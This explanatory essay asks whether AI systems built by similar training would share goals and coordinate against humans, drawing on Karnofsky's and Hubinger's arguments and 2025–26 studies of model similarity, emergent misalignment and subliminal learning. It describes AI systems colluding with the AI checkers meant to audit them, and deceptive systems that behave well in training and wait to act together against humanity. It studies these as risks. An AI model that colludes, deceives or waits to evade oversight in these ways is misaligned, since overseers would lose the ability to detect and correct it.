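# Why AI systems trained by similar processes might share goals and coordinate more with each other than with humans

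## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence expect AI systems trained by the same process, or by very similar ones, to end up with similar goals and to coordinate more easily with each other than with people. A common hope is that in a world with many AI systems, the systems would keep one another in check and no group of them could push humans aside. That check is weak if the systems tend to side with each other. People may have more room to act if the systems tend to conflict, though conflict between powerful systems has dangers of its own.

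The question came up in a short exchange under *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky did not consider whether AI systems would turn on humanity, only whether they would win if they did. He asked readers to assume that people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity".

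One reader asked why anyone should accept the claim. The reader could see how AI systems might coordinate, since Karnofsky had suggested in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other, but not why they would. The reader thought they might do so because they derive from one system and therefore share a goal, and found this somewhat plausible, as intelligent agents do seem to coordinate to achieve their goals. But powerful AI systems might be extreme optimisers, agents that search a very large space of options for the one that scores highest by their goal. The reader suggested that even a very small difference in goals might end cooperation between two such systems, and wondered whether humans could take advantage of the split. Fierce competition at an early stage might give people time to react. A later war between powerful systems would leave humans in roughly the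 position of animals during human wars, where some animals may benefit but none gain the power to shape the world.

In his answer, included in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky wrote that the questions were outside the scope of the essay. He saw no clear answer to whether AI systems would have many goals in common, or whether they would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. But he called the probability of each "at least reasonably high" if all the systems come from highly similar development processes, because such systems would probably be more like each other, in many ways, than like people.

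A similar dispute took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* expected companies to oversee their AI systems largely with other AI systems, and to do it well enough that a general uprising of AI workers was unlikely. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take such good oversight for granted. The commenter then broke the essay's assumption into three parts: AI systems would have to want to coordinate, be willing to, and be able to. The commenter saw trust as the main obstacle, arguing that any channel through which AI systems could come to trust each other is also open to the people who oversee them. If the systems use email, an overseer can read the mailboxes, or pose as an AI system and ask about the plan.

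### How developers make and copy a model

Most of the systems at issue are large neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture, the layout of the computation, determines how the weights combine with an input to produce an output. The developer starts with random weights and runs a procedure that repeatedly changes them slightly in response to examples.

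For a language model, this begins with pretraining. The developer feeds in text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The training procedure uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the penalty, makes a small adjustment, and moves on to the next piece of text. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice and has no settled role.

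Fine-tuning gives the model its role by training the same weights further on narrower material, such as sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, or tasks that carry a reward. Karnofsky's follow-up essay on Cold Takes, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, describes the reward stage as trial and error. The system tries something, at first more or less at random, and receives feedback on how well it did. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make whatever worked more likely. Human judges often decide what counts as working. By the end the system is good at the task, but its developers mostly cannot look inside it to see why. The term "training process" covers architecture, data, pretraining, fine-tuning and rewards.

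Training produces a file of weights. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a developer can load the same file on as many machines as it can pay for. Each instance has its own user, documents and tools, and most systems also choose their tokens partly at random, so two instances with identical weights may behave quite differently. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so an instance loses whatever it picks up in a conversation unless somebody stores it and feeds it back in.

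Running a model costs far less than training it, and Cold Takes gives a calculation of how many copies that allows. Suppose that training the first system with human-level abilities takes 10<sup>30</sup> elementary arithmetic operations, and that running it takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing power that went into training would then pay for

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time,

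or about 300 million years. The developer could run some 300 million instances for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population, of which it would be 5 to 10%, and with the US armed forces, which it would outnumber more than a hundred times. The inputs are rough guesses from 2022 about a system that might arrive around 2036. What matters for the present question is that every one of those workers would be an instance of one model. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to what the comparison takes for granted: that the AI systems can coordinate fluidly across their whole population. Three hundred million workers who cannot act together are a much smaller threat than an army of that size.

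### Goals, coordination, cooperation and collusion

In this argument, an AI system's goal is an outcome that its choices reliably steer towards. A system can have a goal in this sense without desiring anything or being conscious. Cold Takes gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which aimed for checkmate. It worked out what each possible move might lead to and favoured the moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate.

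A chess system's goal is clear, but it can be hard to tell which goal training has given a more general system. Karnofsky imagines an assistant asked to find a great television at a great price. It might pursue a good purchase or a high satisfaction score from the user, and most of the time its behavior would look the same either way. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

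Coordination means that agents fit their actions together, which they can do without a common goal. For example, two AI agents might book deliveries for rival shops that share a loading bay. Each wants its own shop to do well at the other's expense, but both gain if one books mornings and the other afternoons. Agents with a common goal can also fail to coordinate. Two agents might both want to repair a program, but if each renames the same function differently in its half of the code, the program no longer runs.

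Cooperation is a narrower term, meaning that agents act for their joint benefit when each could gain more by acting alone. For example, two agents might share a pool of computing time. Either would finish sooner by taking most of it, but if both try this, both slow down. They cooperate when each uses only half of the time.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which is behind that work, briefly defines the three terms in its *New Report*. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, as with the two software agents. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as undesired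 cooperative behaviour.

Cooperation between AI systems can be undesired by some people and welcome to others. Hammond and colleagues list algorithmic pricing in the German retail petrol market as a case of collusion. Drivers lose when pricing programs keep prices high, but the owners of the petrol stations may be content. In the argument about AI takeover, collusion means cooperation between AI systems against the wishes of the people they work for, as when one agent inflates its results and a second agent, whose job is to check them, lets the inflated results through.

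### Four degrees of similarity

Karnofsky's condition, "highly similar processes", doesn't specify how similar the processes must be. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a forum thread about the economist Robin Hanson's views, thought it quite plausible that rival AI factions would never form, because all the systems would have similar values. The commenter suggested this might happen because the systems were all copies of one base model, or because they were different base models with similar architectures and training. These two cases are quite different, and there are others between them.

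| Relation between the systems | What they share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of one model | Every weight | Inputs, tools, assigned role, random choices while running |
| Fine-tuned variants of one base model | Architecture, pretraining, and the weights from which fine-tuning starts | Later data and rewards, and so the final weights |
| Successive generations from one developer | Much of the data, many methods, often the developer's written rules for behaviour | Size, architecture and usually the pretraining run, and so the weights |
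| Models from different developers | Broad type of architecture, a great deal of public text, the general sequence of training steps | Weights, private data, rewards, the character each developer wants |

The rows can overlap. A developer may train a new model on text written by a rival's model, which passes on some of that model's habits without any of its weights. A developer may also have its current model write or grade training material for the next one, which makes the two models more alike than a list of their ingredients would show.

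An argument that works for one row of the table may fail for the next. If it depends on two systems having exactly the same weights, and so the same response to the same input, it applies only to instances of the same model, whereas an argument that depends on training on the same internet text applies to nearly every language model. The same firm could encounter both cases if it sometimes has one instance of a model prepare its accounts and a second instance audit them, and sometimes uses another developer's model for the audit.

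### The argument and the reply to it

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Developers will build advanced AI systems alike.
2. Systems that developers build alike will get similar goals.
3. Similar goals, or similar reasoning, make it easier for systems to coordinate.
4. This advantage holds among AI systems more than it does between AI systems and humans.

The first premise is about how many AI developers there will be and how much they will copy each other. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be homogeneous.

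The second premise is about what training does, and Cold Takes gives an example of how it could hold even for developers who never speak to each other. Each time a system earns a reward, some digital record of human approval comes with it, so common training methods might repeatedly produce systems that seek such records for their own sake. Many systems from many places would then share a dangerous goal. The premise covers good goals as well as bad ones. If training works as developers hope, the systems will share the goals that people meant them to have, and easy coordination will make them more useful.

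The third premise covers two routes to coordination. One is shared goals, since agents that want the same outcome have less to bargain over. The other is similar reasoning, because agents that reason in the same way can often predict each other and may settle on matching actions without communicating, whatever their goals. In the same Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky also considers AI systems that share neither goals nor a way of reasoning. These systems join forces against humanity first and divide the world afterwards, by fighting over it or by making a deal. This scenario doesn't require the second premise, and Karnofsky wrote that relying on differences between AI systems to protect humanity would make him very nervous.

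The comparison with humans appears in the fourth premise, which does not follow from the other three. Language models learn from human writing, and developers train them to work with people, so whatever makes coordination easy among AI systems might make it nearly as easy between AI systems and humans. Karnofsky gives two reasons why AI systems might coordinate more easily with each other than with humans. They might find it easier to verify and enforce agreements with each other, and they might be willing to reshape the world so radically that humans would be very hard to make a deal with.

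Critics can accept that similar training produces similar goals but deny that the goals would be similar enough for AI systems to coordinate more with each other than with humans. Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for one set of values is nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. If this is true, two extreme optimisers with slightly different goals could each have as much to lose from the other's victory as from a human victory.

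## Whether advanced AI systems will be built alike

Hubinger described a future as homogeneous if the AI systems in use at any one time are very similar. He cared most about similarity in alignment, meaning that the systems either all pursue the goals their developers intended, to about the same degree, or all fail to. He thought it quite plausible that many organisations would develop AI gradually and still end up with systems of basically the same structure and alignment.

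### Five reasons to expect similar systems

Hubinger argued that because running a system costs far less than training it, the developer of the first advanced system would be able to afford many copies. For each new use, running or fine-tuning another copy would be cheaper than training a separate system. Other organisations would face the same costs, and Hubinger expected most of them to buy or license the first system rather than train their own.

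Some organisations will compete with the first developer, such as a government that does not want to depend on another country's AI. Hubinger expected even these competitors to build their systems in basically the same way, because a failed training run would be very expensive and the safest plan is to repeat what has already worked. An organisation willing to take more risks would still build on earlier work.

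AI systems should also remain similar from one generation to the next. Developers will use their first advanced systems to help build better ones, and if those systems are good at alignment work, their successors should be similarly aligned. If people do the alignment work instead, they will probably reuse their old methods. Eventually training will become cheap enough for small and reckless organisations to build something equal to the first advanced system. Hubinger argued that the leading systems would be far ahead by then, so the newcomers' systems would be too weak to threaten humanity's existence.

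### What Hubinger concluded

If this is right, aligned and misaligned advanced systems are unlikely to exist side by side, so people would have little reason to plan for fighting a coalition of misaligned AI systems alongside aligned ones. Hubinger also expected AI systems to coordinate very easily because they would have similar structures or even the same weights. One commenter replied that humans are also very similar to each other and still fail to bargain.

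Another conclusion was that if AI systems shared the same goals, people would probably get no early warning of deception, in which a system behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing other goals. A deceptive system whose goals no other system shared might have to act before it was strong enough, because its developer might soon replace it with a system that had different goals. People would see the attempt fail and learn from it. Systems with the same goals lose little when one replaces another, so they could wait and act together when nobody could undo the result.

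The commenter thought warnings would come anyway, because a system might be too incompetent to hide what it was doing or a researcher might demonstrate the deception convincingly. The commenter thought similarity mainly makes it less likely that one AI system will expose another. Hubinger agreed that similarity would not make deception harder to catch during training, but he was thinking of warnings from real-world harm. He compared the difference to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory versus having Chernobyl as an example. A second commenter agreed with Hubinger and compared the systems to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even if discontent has grown gradually.

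Hubinger concluded that developers must get the alignment of the first advanced system right, because later systems would probably inherit its faults. The first commenter questioned this, reasoning that if developers can learn from a faulty system, their later systems should be better aligned. Hubinger answered that many organisations would copy an existing method even after others had shown it to be unsafe.

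### Homogeneous in what?

The first commenter's main objection was that "homogeneous" means little unless one specifies in what respect. The commenter expected AI systems to have much the same algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and thought that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for many different tasks. High training costs might explain why a tutoring program and a trading program share a base model, but not why they should be equally aligned. The commenter still expected similar alignment across systems, but because people would work to make all of them safe.

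Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do everything its users need. After that, fine-tuning or a clever prompt only has to direct the system to a task it can already do. He did not expect this to change the system's ultimate goal. The system would either try to do the tasks people give it or have some other objective, which it would keep whether it was tutoring or trading. The training that makes the system general would be the same for both uses.

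When the commenter asked whether this already applied to GPT-3, Hubinger suggested that a system would first have to become a fairly coherent "mesa-optimizer", a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective it acquired in training, though he said he felt pretty uncertain. His reply therefore depends on how training forms goals, which cannot be determined from costs. If a general system has one stable objective underlying all its tasks, every variant of it may be aligned or misaligned together. But if each round of fine-tuning can give it new objectives, one careless or malicious company could make its copy of an aligned model misaligned without changing the other copies.

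### The industry in 2025 and 2026

Multiple developers have built advanced systems despite the high cost of training. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models from 11 developers in three countries. Hubinger's expectation that most organisations would rather buy a system than build one fits ordinary businesses better than it fits large technology companies and their best-funded challengers.

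A business that does not want to train a model can rent one or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) noted in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that one leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosted more than 2,000 models. Many such models are fine-tuned variants of a much smaller number of base models, as Hubinger predicted. But many people choose the fine-tuning data, and the original developer does not control their choices, which is the kind of difference the commenter had in mind.

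The best evidence that competitors copy what worked is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company can also distil a rival's model. Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI later accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too.

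In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy.

These accusations come from commercial rivals and a rival government. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw such allegations as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and described distillation as common across the industry. Although the two sides disagree about who broke the rules, they agree that developers often train models on the outputs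 of other models. This practice is enough to make models more alike.

In one public case, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, as *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts. In another, hobbyists and others trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5.

Distillation may copy a model's abilities without copying all of its restrictions. Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards such as those that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons. The company has an interest in making such copies sound dangerous, but the claim is plausible because a developer that collects a rival's answers to programming questions will collect few of its refusals.

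Distillation also weakens Hubinger's argument about latecomers. He expected reckless developers to arrive only after the leaders had moved far ahead, but the US agencies say that distillation makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper. A latecomer could then follow closely with a system that is similar in ability to the leader's but lacks some of its safeguards.

AI systems now help to make their successors. Developers use language models to label training data and to score other models' outputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice. Outsiders know little about the models' training data beyond the public text that the models share. Nakayashiki and Watanabe wanted to include OLMo-3, which has a public training corpus, in their study, but could find no service that ran it. The developers of the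 models they did study have not disclosed their training data.

Most of the industry therefore seems to consist of related model families from competing developers, with many fine-tuned variants of each family. Hubinger's conclusion that AI systems will either all be aligned or all be misaligned is much less secure for models from different families than for copies of one model.

### How similar the models' answers are

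Outsiders cannot inspect most training processes, but they can compare what models produce. Several groups of researchers have looked at models' mistakes. Shared correct answers reveal little about whether models are alike, because two good models will agree wherever both are right.

Kim and colleagues compared models' errors in two existing collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, Stanford's Helm, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In the other, from Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models agreed more often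 when both were wrong if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Goel and colleagues built a measure, called CAPA, that corrects for accuracy and takes account of how confident each model is. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the results over all the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. They then work out the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and calculate

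CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose every question has four options, and each model gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on average. Unrelated models would spread the remaining 0.3 evenly over the three wrong options, so their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A CAPA of zero would mean the models agree no more than unrelated models would.

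Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, was higher among the more capable models. The trend was stronger for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that both pretraining and later training add to the similarity.

Correcting for accuracy may not be enough, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each has an accuracy of 70%, so a simple calculation predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. The true figure is 70.5%, because both tend to succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder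 questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important part of their trend.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that accounting for question difficulty could greatly change how similar models appear. They reanalysed models' answers from Helm and Hugging Face with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, a second experiment showed that this correction can hide real similarity, because if every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much of their design and data in common, the models no longer looked similar. The similarity returned as they added models from other companies.

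High correlations between AI models' forecasting errors are weaker evidence of similar reasoning than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they hadn't thought about any of the questions.

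In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 responses to each of 100 requests with no correct answer, such as a request to describe a range of phone cases. A program converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which the researchers used to score how similar two responses were. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe the phone cases. The researchers suggested shared data, or training on text written by other models, as possible causes.

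The earlier work used pairs of responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, and such pairs naturally have little in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which the earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the new baseline explains only part of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Neither group gave people the same task, so it is unclear how unusual this is.

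Nakayashiki and Watanabe did compare models with humans. They took 120 web documents in which readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes, and asked each of 18 models to rank all the sentences by importance. They treated the top fifth of each ranking as the model's selection and cut the readers' selections to the same size. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model therefore had 14. Two readers shared 4.1 sentences, of which sentence position and length could explain 3.5. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7, of which position and length could explain 5.9. The table gives the remaining agreement as a share of the sentences chosen.

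| Who chose the sentences | Remaining agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice | 0.101 |
| Median of all 153 pairs of models | 0.093 |
| Median of pairs of small models | 0.041 |
| Two human readers | 0.040 |

Two leading models from rival companies agreed with each other about twice as much as GPT-4o agreed with itself. Newer models agreed with each other more than older ones did. Agreement was 0.178 for pairs from 2026 and 0.056 for pairs from 2024, but the newer models in the sample also tended to be larger, so the cause is unclear. Newer models also agreed more with human readers, but none agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other.

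The size of the gap between model and human agreement depends on the method. The researchers kept each model's top choices, but kept a random selection from readers who had highlighted too many sentences. When they applied the readers' method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the two models' agreement fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still about three times the human figure. The models also had a common instruction, while the readers had none. The experiment included no model trained on separate data, so it cannot show how much of the agreement comes from shared training text.

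### Why similar answers do not show similar goals

Nakayashiki and Watanabe went too far when they wrote that studies of errors test whether models are wrong in the same way, while theirs tests "whether they want the same things". A model that ranks sentences on request is following an instruction, and its ranking reveals little about which outcomes it would try to bring about in other situations. In a further test, the researchers told a model to predict what a reader would highlight, instead of ranking sentences by importance. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 39% of its normal agreement with itself, compared with 91% when the original instruction was only reworded. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model was worse at the new task. But its weights stayed the same, so its choices could change greatly without any change in what it had learned in training.

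Mistakes are even weaker evidence about goals. Two chess programs that learned from the same games may misjudge the same endgame even though each is trying to beat the other. Two medical systems might both aim to cure a patient but make different mistakes because one has seen more X-rays.

Systems with different goals can also give the same good answers. Karnofsky's shopping assistant might recommend the same television whether its goal was a good purchase or a high satisfaction score. To tell which goal it has, someone would have to test it in a situation where the two goals call for different actions, such as one where it could raise its score by hiding a fault in the television. Multiple-choice tests and requests for metaphors do not create such situations.

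Shared errors still matter when people use one AI system to check another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)* warns that a count of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. If one company's model prepares a firm's accounts and another company's model audits them, both may misread the same tax rule. The error would get through without collusion or a common goal, and an owner who saw only the approved accounts could not tell a shared mistake from collusion.

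## Whether similar training produces similar goals

AI systems trained in similar ways could still end up with different goals, because many goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The goal a system acquires depends partly on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

### How inductive bias could lead to one goal

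Suppose a program has to find a curve through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The straight line y = x passes through all three, but so does

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the other curve gives 10, and the three points don't determine which is right. A program designed to favor simple formulas will choose the line every time it runs, even if each search starts from a different random curve. A program that accepts the first curve it finds that fits the points may give a different answer each time.

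Neural networks also start from random weights, and developers usually shuffle the training examples, so two runs rarely proceed in the same way. They may still reach similar solutions if training favours those that are simple for the network to represent or quick to find. If Karnofsky's shopping assistant can represent a high satisfaction score more simply than a good purchase, companies with no contact might all end up with assistants that pursue the score. If neither goal has much of an advantage, two runs at one company might by chance produce assistants with different goals.

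### Shared proxies or random goals

When a commenter asked why misaligned systems should have the same goals as each other, Hubinger gave four reasons. Exact copies of a system have the same goal, unless the goal refers to the system that holds it. Misaligned systems that help build their successors could make them misaligned in the same way. Developers may also make new systems by fine-tuning old ones, which Hubinger expected to leave existing goals mostly intact. Finally, systems that share only a basic training process should usually acquire similar proxies, which are goals that correlate with the intended one during training but differ from it. The inductive biases of the process would favour the same simple proxies each time.

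Only the argument from inductive bias applies to rival developers who share no weights and never train on each other's outputs. It is also the hardest to check, because it depends on which goals are simple for a network, and nobody has identified those goals.

By contrast, a commenter in another forum discussion expected failures of inner alignment to produce random goals. Outer alignment means choosing a reward that captures what people want. It fails if a company rewards profit when it should have rewarded good service, and all of the company's systems may then pursue profit. Inner alignment means getting a system to adopt the goal that the reward favours. It fails if the company rewards good service but the system learns some other goal that happened to earn the reward. The commenter thought two such systems were unlikely to learn the same goal.

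Hubinger replied that the goals might look random to people but still be similar across training runs, because they would come more from the biases of the training process than from chance. The commenter also described a way systems could share a goal that doesn't depend on inductive bias. A system whose only goal was something easy to measure, such as making money, might easily build other systems with the goal of helping it do so.

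Neither side offered experimental evidence. Researchers have since tested parts of the question, mostly by measuring language models' preferences, opinions and misbehaviour, which are easier to observe than goals.

### Instances of one model

All instances of a model share whatever goals training has stored in the weights, but an instance's preferences can still depend on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 15 countries in pairs on six questions, such as which country has better vibes and which has a higher life expectancy. They asked each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, using 126,000 prompts per model.

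The researchers then compared every pair of contexts for each model and question. The country rankings differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, even though each model's weights stayed the same. All five models leaned further towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and further towards the Global North when given only the question. Rewording the prompt had much less effect than changing the task.

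Two instances may therefore favour different outcomes because one is writing an essay and the other a script. Since the shifts are systematic, two instances with the same task should tend to shift in the same way. Premise 2 is very strong for instances of one model, and true by definition for any goal the model pursues in every context. It is weaker for goals that appear only in some contexts, because two instances with different jobs might pursue different goals.

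### Fine-tuned variants of one base model

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the new data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This supports the commenter's claim to Hubinger that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning.

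Variants of a model that go wrong for different reasons may go wrong in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three variants of one model, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject (medicine, finance or sports). The variants answered 168 questions outside those subjects, eight times each, and gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The researchers also measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, using the same pairs of answers for every variant. In a validation set of ten pairs, this relative probability rose for nine pairs in every variant, and by almost the same amount on average. The medical variant had written these answers, so fine-tuning on finance or sports had also shifted the model towards the medical variant's misaligned answers.

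If inductive bias pushes training towards one kind of misaligned solution, other solutions should be hard to find. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for them by varying the learning schedule, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights at each point in training. No schedule produced a model that was clearly better aligned and had learned the narrow task equally well. The researchers could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Much of the outcome therefore seems to depend on the starting model.

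However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-source models. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data could determine whether a model became misaligned or recovered. If so, two companies that train the same base model on slightly different data could get quite different results.

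*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated fine-tuning with three random seeds and measured how strongly the resulting models showed cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. Some biases were stable across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The average over the seeds still correlated strongly with the biases of the original fine-tuned model.

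*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found less variation in political preferences. The researchers trained three models on mixtures of material favouring different parties, using five training methods and three seeds. When the material was unbalanced, the models exaggerated the imbalance with all three seeds. The models' scores for agreement with the Democratic side typically varied between seeds by 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method.

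Both experiments used the same pretrained model throughout and varied only the fine-tuning, so they test how much chance matters once a base model exists. Hubinger's argument about shared proxies also covers systems trained from scratch. Testing that would require pretraining a capable model several times, which would be very expensive.

Some leanings from pretraining survive fine-tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score possible answers while a developer fine-tunes another model. A reward model usually starts as a language model. When the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human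 preferences.

Across many prompts, ten leading reward models differed by the base model they were built on: those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. When they trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings, the difference persisted.

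This partly supports Hubinger's view that fine-tuning preserves what is already in a model, although ranking single words is very different from pursuing a goal. Premise 2 is fairly strong for variants that receive ordinary fine-tuning for different jobs, because they start with the same tendencies and keep many of them. It is much weaker if some of the companies fine-tune carelessly or want a model that behaves badly.

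### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Hubinger suggests that AI systems could shape their successors, and subliminal learning shows that a trait can pass from one model to another without any plan. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

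Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In an open-weight Qwen model, it appeared for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, but not for most other animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have also transferred capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

The original experiments found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights toward the teacher's, so a student trained on the teacher's numbers can also pick up its preference for cats.

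*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains more of the mechanism. A model represents each token internally as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Telling the teacher that it loves cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to these representations. The student learns to add a similar vector because this helps it predict the teacher's output. Different models represent the same concept with different numbers, so a vector that helps a model predict its own biased output may be useless for predicting another model's. For example, adding OLMo's steering vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting number lists generated by Qwen.

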